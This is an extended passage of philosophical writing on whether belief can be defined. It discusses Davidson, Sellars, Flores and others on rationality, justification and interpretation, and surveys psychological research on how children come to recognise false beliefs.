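According to Ellis, Donald Davidson holds that anyone who attributes beliefs correctly must be sensitive to norms of rationality and coherence, and concludes that no strict laws connect mental and physical events. McDowell and William Child have developed the idea that these norms are *uncodifiable*, meaning that no set of rules captures what it is rational to think or do. Aristotle anticipated this idea when he said that generalisations about ethics hold only "for the most part".

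The argument is that to work out what somebody believes, we have to consider what it would make sense for him to believe. A definition of belief in other terms would therefore have to contain or imply an account of what makes sense. But no such account is possible, because any rule we write down will have exceptions we didn't foresee.

For example, a detective might adopt the rule of believing what several independent witnesses agree on. When four statements agree word for word, she suspects that the witnesses rehearsed them, so she adds an exception for statements that match too closely. But if all the witnesses report the same car number plate, she should expect an exact match. In each case a sensible person can see what to do, but couldn't work it out from the rule.

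This is persuasive as a description of good judgement but weaker as an argument against defining belief, because people often don't believe what they ought to. Lewis's platitudes concern what people *typically* do, and he asks only that most of the platitudes be true. A rough account of how people respond to evidence might distinguish beliefs from hopes, even if the detective couldn't use it to decide what to think about her witnesses. Davidson would reply that we can't treat rationality as just one more rough regularity, because we rely on it to decide what all of somebody's beliefs are.

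If the argument works, it shows that nobody can state conditions that give the right answer in every case. Such conditions may still exist, because Davidson accepts that beliefs supervene on physical facts, and Jackson's endless list requires only that.

A defender of the argument from sorting will probably say that the detective has a finite brain too. A big enough program could do whatever she does when she sees that a rule has failed, and its weights would codify her judgement. McDowell can answer that they would codify only *her* judgement, including her mistakes, and not what it is rational to think. The dispute then depends on whether there is a right answer beyond what people like her could ever be brought to accept. If there isn't, a finite description should be possible, though it might not be informative. If there is, rationality may well be uncodifiable, but it becomes harder to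 understand how finite people are so good at recognising it.

### Mrs Malaprop

In Richard Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, Mrs Malaprop boasts of "a nice derangement of epitaphs". The audience understands that she means a nice arrangement of epithets, although nobody taught them that "epitaph" can mean "epithet". Davidson used the phrase as the title of a 1986 paper arguing that understanding people doesn't depend on having learned a shared set of rules.

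Davidson distinguishes a listener's *prior theory*, which is how she is prepared to interpret a speaker before he says anything, from her *passing theory*, which is how she actually interprets what he says. Mrs Malaprop's listeners start by expecting "epitaph" to mean an inscription on a tomb, and adjust when this makes no sense. Communication succeeds if speaker and listener end up sharing the passing theory, but they can't have learned it in advance, since it may fit only one speaker on one occasion. Davidson says people arrive at passing theories by "wit, luck, and wisdom", with the help of rough maxims. He thinks we could no more reduce this process to rules than we could the invention of new scientific theories.

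People attribute beliefs in much the same way. Joe, who is too stingy to share his beer, tells a guest that there is none left and stands in front of the fridge. A guest who knows him well will conclude that Joe believes there is beer in it. No list of the signs of that belief includes denying it and blocking the fridge door, and the guest didn't learn to read Joe by memorising one. So people who agree about a new case need not be applying a pattern they all learned beforehand, though the argument from sorting invites us to assume that they are.

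The guest's brain may work in some regular way that nobody has described, so Davidson hasn't shown that there is no pattern in how people interpret one another. Even if there are no rules for *detecting* a belief, belief may have a definition, just as measles is a particular infection however hard it is to diagnose. Davidson's argument counts against a definition of belief only if what makes something a belief is that good interpreters would find it.

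## Whether an analysis of belief must appeal to justification

If Davidson's followers are right that we can't attribute beliefs without considering what it would make sense to believe, an account of belief may have to include something about justification. This is awkward, because beliefs are usually justified by other beliefs.

Suppose Ana believes that the bridge is closed. She believes it because she believes that a notice in the shop window says so, and that the council doesn't put up false notices. If we try to explain why her state is a belief by saying what would justify it, we will have to mention these other beliefs, so we will be using the notion we wanted to explain. In general terms, the argument is:

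1. A state is a belief only if it answers to reasons.
2. To explain what it is for a state to answer to reasons, we have to say what would justify it.
3. What justifies a belief is largely other beliefs.
4. So an account of what belief is has to mention belief.

This argument combines claims from different philosophers, few of whom would accept all of it. Helton defends a version of the claim that beliefs must answer to reasons in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (2020), and Flores defends another in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, a chapter of the 2026 collection *The Nature of Belief*. The link between reasons and justification comes from Wilfrid Sellars. Davidson held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, a stronger claim than step 3.

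### Reasons, truth and evidence

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that when we say somebody knows something, we place her state in "the logical space of reasons" and do not just describe her. We take her to be able to justify what she says. A thermometer may register the temperature more reliably than a person can guess it, but it cannot justify its reading.

Sellars's remark is about knowledge, and people can believe things that they can't justify. McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, argues that it applies to belief too. We make sense of a person's belief by setting it among her other beliefs, desires and values, and seeing why it was reasonable for her to hold it. For example, Ana believes that she will be late because she believes that the bridge is closed and that the detour takes an hour. Explanations in physics instead show that an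 event is an instance of how things regularly happen. Some notions are used mainly to make sense of people, and McDowell agrees with Davidson that we can't hope to define them in terms of notions that aren't used that way.

This is a good description of how we understand reasonable beliefs, but it doesn't show that every belief must answer to reasons. On McDowell's strict version of the requirement, a person is in the space of reasons only if she can step back from what she is inclined to think or do and ask whether she has good reason for it, and McDowell thinks this takes language. But he also accepts that animals without language have beliefs, such as a dog's belief that its dinner is in the bowl, so the strict requirement can't hold for all beliefs.

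Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, ask how believing something differs from assuming or imagining it. In all three cases a person regards something as true, and an assumption can lead her to act just as a belief would. Ana might assume that the bridge is closed so that she can work out how early she would have to leave, then drop the assumption once she has her answer. They say a belief differs from an assumption in two ways. It is *regulated for truth*, meaning roughly that it tends to come and go with the evidence. It is also correct if and only if it is true, whereas Ana's assumption is not a mistake if the bridge turns out to be open.

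Shah and Velleman support this standard of correctness by arguing that when people ask themselves whether to believe something, they immediately ask whether it is true. If a president asserts that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, a listener deciding whether to believe it will wonder whether Iraq has them, not whether it would be pleasant to think so. Wishful thinking does influence what people believe, so evidence doesn't fully control belief. Yet when a person explicitly deliberates about what to believe, only truth seems to count. Shah and Velleman think this is because anyone who thinks of an attitude as a belief already judges it by whether it is true.

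Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, object that the only plausible norm here is that we *may* believe something if and only if it is true. If Ana discovered that the bridge was closed, she would then have permission to believe it but would still have to decide whether to, and in practice she has no such decision to make. A simpler explanation may be that people who wonder whether to believe the president usually want to know whether he is right.

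Even if Shah and Velleman are right, a standard of truth is not a standard of justification. Whether Ana's belief is correct depends on the bridge, and we can say so without mentioning anything else she believes. The standard of truth therefore doesn't support the argument that belief must be explained through belief. That argument depends on the idea that a belief must respond to evidence.

### Beliefs that nobody could give up

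Helton argues that people are always able, though not necessarily inclined, to revise their beliefs in response to strong enough evidence against them. The argument is that someone who has such evidence rationally ought to revise her belief, and that nobody ought to do what she can't do with her existing psychological mechanisms and skills. For example, a person who can't read Mandarin isn't obliged to change her mind because of a Mandarin text in front of her, though a fluent reader might be.

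An obvious counterexample is a man so fond of a friend that he can't accept overwhelming evidence that she stole from him. Surely he still ought to accept it. Helton agrees, but says that the man has the skills and mechanisms he needs to do so. Helton's view is that his affection prevents him, and because affection is a state of mind, he is still able to change his view in the sense that matters.

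Helton accepts a more surprising consequence. Sheryl has good evidence that the farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to give up this view but does no other damage. When the market moves to Sundays, she sees the flyers and her friends keep telling her, but she still turns up every Friday to shop. Helton concludes that Sheryl doesn't *believe* that the market is on Fridays and must instead have some other attitude, such as supposing or pretending that it is.

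This is hard to accept. Sheryl isn't pretending in any ordinary sense. On Helton's view, she stopped believing it as soon as she had the lesion, even if the market hadn't moved yet and she still said, did and expected just what she had the day before.

Helton replies that a person can sincerely assert something, act on it and draw conclusions from it without believing it. Helton's example is Carolyn, a teenager in a novel whose uncle is abusing her. Carolyn has an elaborate fantasy that he is a vampire, and she lives by it. Helton suggests that she believes he is abusing her and that the fantasy is her way of coping. That seems right about Carolyn, whose belief about the abuse explains the fantasy, but Sheryl has no such second view of the market.

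In *Extending the Space of Reasons*, Haddock draws a different conclusion from a similar case. Biology has given a man a racist belief that he can't give up, although he sees no reason to think it is true. Haddock agrees with Helton that nobody is rationally required to do what he can't, but doesn't deny that the man has the belief. Instead, Haddock treats the case as a problem for the principle that believing always brings such requirements. His conclusion is more convincing, because we can be surer that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays than of a general principle about what rationality requires.

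### A capacity that may go unexercised

Flores starts from what people need the notion of belief for. This method comes from Edward Craig, who suggested that people need to identify good informants and asked whether the notion of knowledge is what we would expect if it served that purpose. Flores proposes that one purpose of the notion of belief is to pick out attitudes that we can change by offering evidence. A neighbour gives Ana a reason to change her mind if he tells her that he has just driven over the bridge, but not if he shouts at her until she agrees with him.

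A more familiar suggestion is that we use the notion of belief to explain and predict what people do. Flores accepts this, but replies that desires also explain what people do, so this use can't tell us which attitudes are beliefs. Functionalists can answer that beliefs play a particular role in explaining action, because they guide people towards what they desire, and that it is useful to have a word for this role. So Flores has probably found one use of the notion, but not one that must settle what counts as a belief.

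Flores next asks what has to be true of Ana for it to be worth offering her evidence. Her neighbour will want her to be within earshot and likely to respond sensibly before he loses patience. But whether Ana has a belief can't depend on her neighbour's patience, so Flores leaves out everything that is particular to him. Requiring that Ana change her mind whoever gave her the evidence would be too strong, because many ordinary beliefs are harder to shift than that, and requiring only that she might do so by some freak accident would be too weak. Flores instead requires that a person who believes something have the *capacity* to revise that belief rationally when she gets evidence about it, and calls this the Evidence-Responsiveness Constraint.

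This test is less demanding than McDowell's requirement, because it doesn't require language or reflection. Bees seem to update their mental maps when another bee's dance tells them where pollen is, and Flores thinks that is probably enough. Caterpillars fail the test. They climb trees by following the light, and if an experimenter puts a lamp at the bottom, they climb down and starve.

The constraint also separates believing from imagining. Somebody marking essays in her flat may imagine that she is on a tropical holiday. Her beliefs about where she is respond to the sight of the essays, but she can go on imagining the beach.

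Clinical delusions are a harder test, and philosophers disagree about whether they are beliefs. Patients often keep them despite direct counter-evidence. Flores (2021) explains in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* that some philosophers take delusions to be beliefs and conclude that a belief need not respond to evidence. Flores replies that people can have a capacity but be prevented from exercising it. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, though it won't break if you drop it. Similarly, a patient may have the capacity to revise a delusion, but strange perceptual experiences may keep seeming to confirm it, or it may be too painful to admit that something has gone badly wrong.

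Flores gives two reasons to think that patients have the capacity to respond to evidence against their delusions. They put a lot of effort into avoiding such evidence, which would be pointless if it had no effect on them. And in cognitive behavioural therapy, many patients give up their delusion after considering the evidence against it.

The first reason is weak, because people also avoid things that merely upset them. Therapy is better evidence, but it might sometimes give patients the capacity rather than reveal it, just as a year of Mandarin classes gives students the ability to read Mandarin. Flores also cites research suggesting that patients who get better at overriding their biases find it easier to abandon delusions, but it is hard to say whether they have removed an obstacle or learned a skill.

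The same difficulty applies to Sheryl. If her lesion only blocks the capacity, as foam round a glass keeps it from breaking, we can say that she believes the market is on Fridays, but if the lesion has destroyed the capacity, she doesn't believe it. Flores accepts that attitudes nobody could ever revise are not beliefs, and compares them with the fixed assumptions built into our vision. But the more obstacles we allow, the fewer attitudes the constraint excludes, so we need a way to tell when a capacity is blocked and when it is lost.

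In a footnote, Flores mentions a weaker view, that responding to evidence is typical of beliefs but not necessary for them. Sheryl's belief would then be an untypical one, much as patience is an untypical game. Flores is open to this view but prefers the strict one, partly because it gives psychologists a single clear category to study. The weaker view fits the cases better. It is also close to the view of functionalists, who, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, usually count getting evidence for something as a *typical* cause of believing it. If it is only a typical cause, we can describe it as Lewis does, by mentioning things like rain and open eyes, without asking what justifies what.

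### The circle in the definition

Suppose nevertheless that every belief must be open to rational revision. Flores says that "rationally" refers here to the norms for updating *beliefs*. This is not a problem for Flores, who is stating only a necessary condition. But to make this condition part of a definition of belief, we would have to explain rational updating without mentioning belief.

One way to try is with a formula. Flores suggests that when nothing interferes, people update their beliefs roughly as Bayes's theorem requires. Suppose Ana starts with a confidence of 0.1 that the bridge is closed. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance of a notice in the window if it is closed, and a 0.05 chance if it is open. When she sees the notice, her new confidence should be

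(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67.

The formula relates numbers to one another and doesn't mention belief. We could therefore use Lewis's method and say that there is a state that assigns numbers to propositions, changes them roughly as the formula describes, and combines with desires to produce action.

But the formula doesn't determine which starting numbers are reasonable. A man who thinks the notice is equally likely to appear whether the bridge is open or closed will stay at 0.1, and he follows the formula perfectly. If no set of rules can determine which starting numbers are reasonable, as people who think rationality is uncodifiable would expect, the formula doesn't fully capture rational revision. As with Lewis's platitudes, though, a rough fit might be enough to define belief.

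Other philosophers think the circle is unavoidable. Alan Millar, as Haddock's paper explains, holds that someone who believes a proposition is committed to believing whatever follows from it, if she takes a view on the matter. The notion of believing appears twice in this principle. We can explain why aspirin relieves headaches by its chemical structure, which we can describe without mentioning headaches. Haddock reports that Millar thinks the search for a similar explanation of why beliefs bring commitments will fail.

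A circular analysis may be harmless, though. In *Two Types of Circularity* (1997), Lloyd Humberstone distinguished an account that uses the notion it is meant to explain from one that we can't apply without first knowing whether the notion applies. For example, the account "a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in good light" uses the word "red", but we can find out how a tomato looks to people without first settling whether it is red. The account may therefore help us find out which things are red.

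J. A. Burgess (2008) pointed out that colour accounts don't pass this test so easily, since we might need to know some colours to tell which people and lights are normal. He thought the test was too strict, because we usually need only good grounds for calling something red, not a guarantee that it is. Rosanna Keefe (2002) argued that whether circularity matters depends on what the account is for, so an account that would fail as a definition may still work as an elucidation.

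The interpretationists' condition is circular but usable, because we can ask skilled interpreters what Ana believes without settling the question first. The idea that a belief is a state that other beliefs could justify is harder to use. To find out whether Ana's state about the bridge is a belief, we would have to find out whether her state about the notice is one, and for that we would have to look at her state about the council. We never get an answer by taking her states one at a time, but we might by considering them all together, as Ruth did with Oru's sentences, or as Lewis defines several mental terms at once.

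### The chain of justifying beliefs

A different worry is that Ana's belief may never be justified. It rests on her belief about the notice, which rests on her belief that her eyes are working, and so on. If every belief needs another one to justify it, the chain has no end.

This old problem about justification would remain even if we had a perfect definition of belief. It would affect what belief is only if a state had to be justified to be a belief, and neither Flores nor Helton thinks it must be. If a dream led Ana to believe that the bridge was closed, she would have an unjustified belief, but she could still be capable of giving it up.

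There are several ways to stop the chain of justifications. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom holds that people are entitled to many of their beliefs by default, until somebody has a good reason to challenge them. If Ana's neighbour challenges her belief by saying that he has just driven over the bridge, she owes him an answer, but she doesn't if he just keeps asking "And how do you know that?" Wittgenstein thought that in practice our justifications run out. In §217 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he writes that once he has exhausted them, he has reached bedrock and his "spade is turned".

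Sellars worried about a version of the problem that goes back in time. He thought Jones can know by looking that something is green only if he also knows that when he says "This is green" in good light, the thing usually is green. It seems that Jones must have learned this from earlier observations. But to know what he was observing then, he would already have needed the same general knowledge.

Sellars answers that Jones first acquired the verbal habit of saying "green" at the right moments, and that at first his doing so didn't express knowledge. Now that he knows more, he can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence that he is reliable. People often remember facts in this way that they didn't know at the time. A woman may remember that she once sat next to the mayor on a train, although she had no idea then who he was.

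These replies leave the definition circular, because the belief at the end of the chain is still a belief. But Sellars's answer shows that the circularity need not stop anyone from *acquiring* beliefs. If Ana needed one belief before she could have any, she could never start, but she might acquire many at about the same time, based on habits that were not yet beliefs.

### The regress of interpreters

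Interpretationists must also address a regress in which each interpreter's beliefs depend on a further interpreter. Byrne's *Interpretivism* examines the view that a person, say Ana, believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter, suitably informed, would be disposed to say that she does. Like Ruth with Oru, this interpreter can't start with a list of Ana's beliefs, but may know how Ana moves, what sounds she makes, and whether her ears go red.

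Byrne considers an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a brainless human body so that it behaves just like a person. Peacocke thinks that this body has no beliefs. Suppose he is right, and the reason is that thinking Martians control it. The ideal interpreter would then have to find out whether the Martians think. But the Martians might be controlled by Venusians, who might in turn be controlled by Plutonians, and she might never reach a verdict.

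Byrne replies that the Martians are irrelevant to the example. Shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it inside the body's skull ought to make no difference to whether we think the body has beliefs. The interpreter may need to know what controls the body, but she can know this without knowing whether anybody is thinking.

This is a good reply, but limiting the interpreter's information makes it harder for her to find all of a person's beliefs. Byrne imagines a man walking alone in a forest who glimpses a rabbit, gives no sign of having seen it, and soon forgets it. He briefly believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but nothing he did would reveal this. The interpreter would have to know what he *would* have done if, for example, he had met a rabbit hunter. No ordinary interpreter knows many facts of this kind, which is partly why Byrne rejects the view.

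The regress also seems to be a problem only for the constitutive version of interpretationism. Byrne compares the plain "if and only if" claim with the claim that something is morally good if and only if an impartial observer would judge that it is, and sees no obvious reason to think that the observer's verdict *makes* it good. If the interpreter's judgements merely match Ana's beliefs, and don't produce them, neither Ana nor the interpreter needs an interpreter in order to have beliefs.

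The view could also explain why beliefs supervene on physical facts, since the interpreter would give different verdicts on two people only if they or their surroundings differed physically. Belief would depend on physical facts although nobody could define it in physical terms.

### Starting from what is rational

Robert Williams, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), avoids the regress of interpreters by leaving out the interpreter's mind. On his account, roughly, the correct interpretation of a person is whichever assignment of beliefs and desires makes the most rational sense of what she is disposed to do, given the evidence she has had. We can think of this assignment as a list, which isn't anybody's opinion and so doesn't need an interpreter of its own.

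For example, Ana reads the notice and then sets off an hour early by the long road. If we say that she believes the bridge is closed and wants to be on time, we interpret her as reasonable. Saying that she believes the bridge is open and loves long drives would also explain the journey, but it would imply that she ignored the notice.

Williams builds rationality into his account openly, whereas functionalists usually try to use only causes and effects. He also needs to describe Ana's evidence and actions without mentioning her beliefs, so he gives separate accounts of perception and intention. If facts about rationality depend on what people believe, the account is circular. If they don't, he may have explained Ana's beliefs in other terms, though not purely physical ones.

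The argument from justification therefore mainly threatens attempts to define belief in physical or causal terms. Even then, it does so only if every belief must answer to reasons, and Sheryl's case suggests that some don't. Sellars called it a "radical mistake" to think that we can fully analyse facts about knowing in other terms. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits him with the first explicit functionalist treatment of states that are about something, so he evidently thought that a state could have a place among reasons and still be the state it is because of its role.

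The argument also doesn't show that the concept of belief is primitive. Someone who can't do without the notion of a reason might still use it, along with truth and evidence, to define belief. To rule this out, a primitivist would have to argue that we can't understand these other notions unless we already understand belief. That is plausible for justification, since beliefs are the main things we call justified. It is less plausible for evidence, because muddy paw prints are evidence that a fox has been on the lawn even if nobody ever sees them.

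## How people learn to recognise beliefs

The guest who works out that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge has had years of practice with other people. Wittgenstein thought we learn the word "game" from a few examples and then apply it to new cases ourselves. If we learn to recognise beliefs in a similar way, the comparison with games describes how people acquire the notion as well as how they use it. But children might be born able to recognise beliefs, or develop the ability without learning it, as they develop teeth. As the example of puppies showed, neither possibility would settle whether belief has a definition.

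### Maxi's chocolate

It is hard to test whether a child understands belief. Suppose Oru believes that a boat is coming, and one is. A child who predicts that he will go to the jetty may be thinking only about the boat. Psychologists therefore ask children about people with false beliefs, whose actions depend on what they believe and not on how things are.

In the best-known test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Four- and five-year-olds often say the cupboard, but most three-year-olds say the drawer. In another version, children discover that a crayon box contains sweets, then say what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think it contains.

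By the late 1990s, psychologists had tried many versions of the test and disagreed about the results. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies with 591 conditions (a condition is one group of children taking one version of the test). Its main analysis used the 362 conditions that met stricter standards and in which children were asked about somebody else's belief. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At three years and eight months they were right half the time, and from age four they did reliably better than chance. The odds of a correct answer nearly tripled with each year of age.

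Nearly all the tests offer two answers, so children who were guessing would be right about half the time. The youngest children do much worse than that, because they consistently expect Maxi to look where the chocolate really is. They make the same mistake about themselves. After saying that the box would contain crayons and then seeing the sweets, many say they thought all along that it contained sweets. Wellman and colleagues compared 117 conditions about the child's own belief with 118 similar ones about another person's and found no difference. If "belief" named a feeling that we each know from our own case, as Hume thought, we might expect children to do better with their own beliefs. This isn't a conclusive objection to Hume, since the children have to remember a belief they no longer hold.

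Children do better on some versions of the test, such as those in which somebody moves the chocolate to play a trick on Maxi. But these versions helped older children about as much as younger ones, and children still went from mostly wrong to mostly right as they grew. Wellman and colleagues conclude that children's concept of the mind changes in these years, rather than that young children understand belief but find the test confusing.

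Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta-Analysis*, reply that the analysis tells us nothing new about the mechanisms behind the change. They have a point, because scores would also rise if children understood belief from the start and only slowly learned to stop saying where the chocolate really is. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. They found a moderate association between success on false-belief tests and executive function, which includes the ability to hold back a tempting answer. So self-control probably matters, but it is unclear whether children need it to acquire the notion of belief or only to show that they have it.

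Passing the test may also show less than it seems to. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020) point out in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* that four- and five-year-olds fail some modified versions, and even some apparently easier tests in which the character's belief is true. Some psychologists infer that these children don't yet understand belief, while others think the children misunderstand why an adult would ask such an obvious question.

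### What babies expect

Babies can't answer questions about what someone believes, but they tend to look longer at events that surprise them. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a 2005 experiment in which Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used this to test 15-month-olds. An actor left a toy in one place, and it moved somewhere else while she was away. When she came back, the babies looked longer if she searched in the toy's new place than if she searched where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon inferred that the babies expected her to act on her false belief.

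If so, children recognise false beliefs more than two years before they can answer correctly about Maxi. But the babies may have relied on something simpler, such as the rule that people look for things where they left them. They could follow that rule without any notion of belief, though it wouldn't help them predict where someone would look after being told that the toy was somewhere else.

Other laboratories have struggled to repeat such results. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to build on the looking-time experiments with 18-month-olds, but found no sign that the children had clear expectations about what a person with a false belief would do. They suggest that children of this age may track whether others know something without consistently tracking what others believe.

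A second method uses a camera to record where a child looks just before somebody acts. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that most of the 20 two-year-olds they tested looked towards the place where a person with a false belief would go. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues repeated the experiment as exactly as they could with 160 children and the participation of two of the original researchers (*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, 2021). Only about half the children looked to the right place, even when they could have predicted the action without considering anyone's beliefs. That casts doubt on the method but doesn't show that two-year-olds can't recognise beliefs.

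Researchers from many laboratories, including Baillargeon, have since collaborated on a project called ManyBabies 2. They began with an easier question than false belief, which was whether people look in different places depending on whether the person they are watching knows something. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 703 adults did, but that 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months didn't, at least not in the way the researchers had predicted. In pilot studies, toddlers had been able to look ahead to where somebody with a goal would go. They may not distinguish knowledge from ignorance, or the experiment may have failed to bring the ability out.

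The evidence that babies recognise false beliefs is therefore much weaker than it seemed in 2007, although nobody has shown that they can't. Some psychologists think that babies and older children do different things. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, propose that people have a quick system, which works in babies as well as adults and tracks only "belief-like states", and a more flexible one that develops later. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) suggest instead that understanding begins when children deal with a mistaken person face to face, and that only later can they stand back and judge the mistake. On this view, a toddler might pull her father away from the wrong drawer a year or more before she could say what he thinks is in it. That would fit the comparison with games well, since children join in games before they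 can say much about them.

### Deaf children and late language

Children hear a great deal of talk about what people think, and psychologists can't take it away to test its effect. But many deaf children miss much of this talk in their early years because their parents are hearing and sign little or not at all. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews how these children's reasoning about mental states develops.

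Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave two versions of a test like Maxi's to 26 deaf Australian children with an average age of ten and a half. All had normal non-verbal intelligence, but only 35% passed both versions. Two of the children had deaf parents who signed, and both of these children did well. Peterson and Siegal then compared larger groups on three false-belief tasks:

| Group | Number | Average age | Tasks passed, out of 3 |
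|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, hearing family, learned to sign late | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Deaf, with a fluent signer at home | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Partly deaf, using speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The late signers did much worse than hearing children half their age. Deaf children with a signer at home did as well as the hearing children, so deafness itself doesn't explain the gap. The three deaf groups also didn't differ in non-verbal intelligence or in their teachers' ratings of their language. Peterson and Siegal think the late signers missed early conversations about things nobody can point to, such as what Grandma thinks.

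Continuing to have such conversations may matter too. Meristo and his colleagues gave a longer set of tests to deaf children in Estonia and Sweden who had signed from birth. Children whose schools taught in both sign and speech scored 82%, the same as hearing children, while those whose schools relied on speech and lip-reading scored 56%. The groups had only 11 and 13 children, and the schools may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this result if recognising beliefs takes practice.

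Striking evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who came together in special schools created a new sign language, which later pupils made richer. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested adults who had learned an early form of the language as children, along with younger signers. According to Scientific American, the test needs few words. A series of pictures shows two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. The signer then chooses between two final pictures, which show the boy who left looking either under the bed or in the new place.

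Adults who had grown up with the early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language had few signs for thinking and knowing, and they failed a test of recognising false beliefs. Pyers and Senghas followed the signers for two years, and those whose language developed in that time also got better at the test. The adults had lived among other people all their lives, so ordinary social experience had evidently not been enough to teach them to recognise false beliefs.

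A study by Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl, which Meristo and Surian also review, supports the same conclusion. It tested understanding of false beliefs with cartoons, such as one of a boy who thinks he has hooked a fish when it is really an old boot. Of the 11 Nicaraguans who had learned to sign before the age of ten, 10 passed, compared with 4 of the 11 who had learned after twelve. When the late learners retold a silent cartoon, they still mentioned what was in the characters' minds, though they often left out ignorance and deception. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result in deaf adults with almost no language, who could work out what another person sees but had only a limited understanding of false beliefs.

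The Nicaraguan adults who failed the tests may still have expectations about mistaken people that the tests didn't reveal. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* points out that nobody had tested these adults by recording where they looked. But misunderstanding the questions can't fully explain their failure, since they only had to choose a picture.

Language might help children recognise beliefs by giving them words such as "think", or by giving them the grammar to use those words. "The boy thinks that he has caught a fish" can be true even if "he has caught a fish" is false. Philosophers use this kind of "that" clause to report beliefs. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, deaf children with delayed language are late to recognise false beliefs even on tests that use very few words, and both their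 vocabulary and their grasp of such clauses predict how well they do.

### Training

If recognising beliefs is a skill that people learn, teaching should improve it. In *Worse Theory of Mind in Only-Children Compared to Children With Siblings*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied 28 children aged four and five who had failed false-belief tests. They showed 13 of them animations that used verbs such as "think", and these children improved. *Mentalization-based interventions in schools for enhancing socio-emotional competencies and positive behaviour* covers two school programmes in which children discussed what characters in stories were thinking, one with 72 children aged eight and nine and the other with 91 aged nine and ten. In both, they improved more than other children on harder tests of understanding minds, and the younger group was still ahead two months later. But children that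 old can usually pass false-belief tests such as the question about Maxi, so these programmes show how people get better at the skill, not how they first acquire it.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of social cognition training success* combines 12 randomised trials with 875 participants, who were either young children or people over 60. On average, the trained groups scored 3.4 standard deviations higher than the others. By comparison, the average heights of men and women are only about two standard deviations apart. The results varied so much between trials that the average isn't very informative, though it seems training can help.

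### Reading minds and reading print

Heyes and Frith, in *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (2014), argue that adults teach children to recognise beliefs much as they teach them to read. Both skills involve getting meaning from signs, whether printed letters or a person's movements. Both depend on particular areas of the brain, and some people inherit conditions that make them difficult, such as dyslexia and autism. Nobody is born able to read print, since writing is only about five thousand years old, so specialised brain areas and inherited difficulties don't show that we are born to read minds. Heyes and Frith accept that babies have mechanisms that lead them to anticipate people's behaviour correctly, which they call "implicit" mind reading. But they think that "explicit" mind reading, which we use when we say what somebody believes, passes from one generation to the next by verbal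 instruction.

Strickland and Jacob object in *Why reading minds is not like reading words* that there have been many societies without writing, but none in which healthy adults can't attribute beliefs and desires. They also say that adults drill children in reading but not in attributing beliefs. Heyes answers that adults do much of this teaching in conversation, without thinking of it as teaching. The evidence from late signers supports her. A skill found in every society can also be one that people have to learn, as cooking is.

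Strickland and Jacob's main objection is that the proposal is circular. They argue that a child can learn from a teacher only if she recognises that he is trying to tell her something, so she would have to read his mind before he could teach her to read minds. Heyes replies that animals and people learn a lot from one another without recognising any intention to teach, and that a child might start with a little understanding and use it to acquire more. Sellars similarly thought that Jones could pick up the habit of saying "green" at the right moments before he understood what he was doing.

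The objection works against the claim that *all* understanding of minds comes from teaching, but it is weaker against the claim that children learn to recognise *beliefs* this way. A child who sees that her mother wants to show her something has recognised an intention, and could use that to learn about beliefs later. Jacob replies that we usually can't understand somebody's action as a way of getting what she wants unless we also attribute beliefs to her. Chisholm had made much the same point about desire and belief. But a toddler who sees her mother reach for a cup need not think about where her mother *believes* the cup is, because she can go by where it actually is. That would also explain why three-year-olds expect Maxi to go to the drawer.

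To think that Leila believes the cat is on the mat, a child has to think about a thought. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has never seen an explanation of how anyone could learn to do that from scratch, and compares it to teaching an animal that sees in black and white to see colours. His challenge is fair, but it resembles the argument, which Carey rejects, that people can learn only concepts they could already put together from others. If children can learn primitive concepts, as Carey thinks, belief could be one of them.

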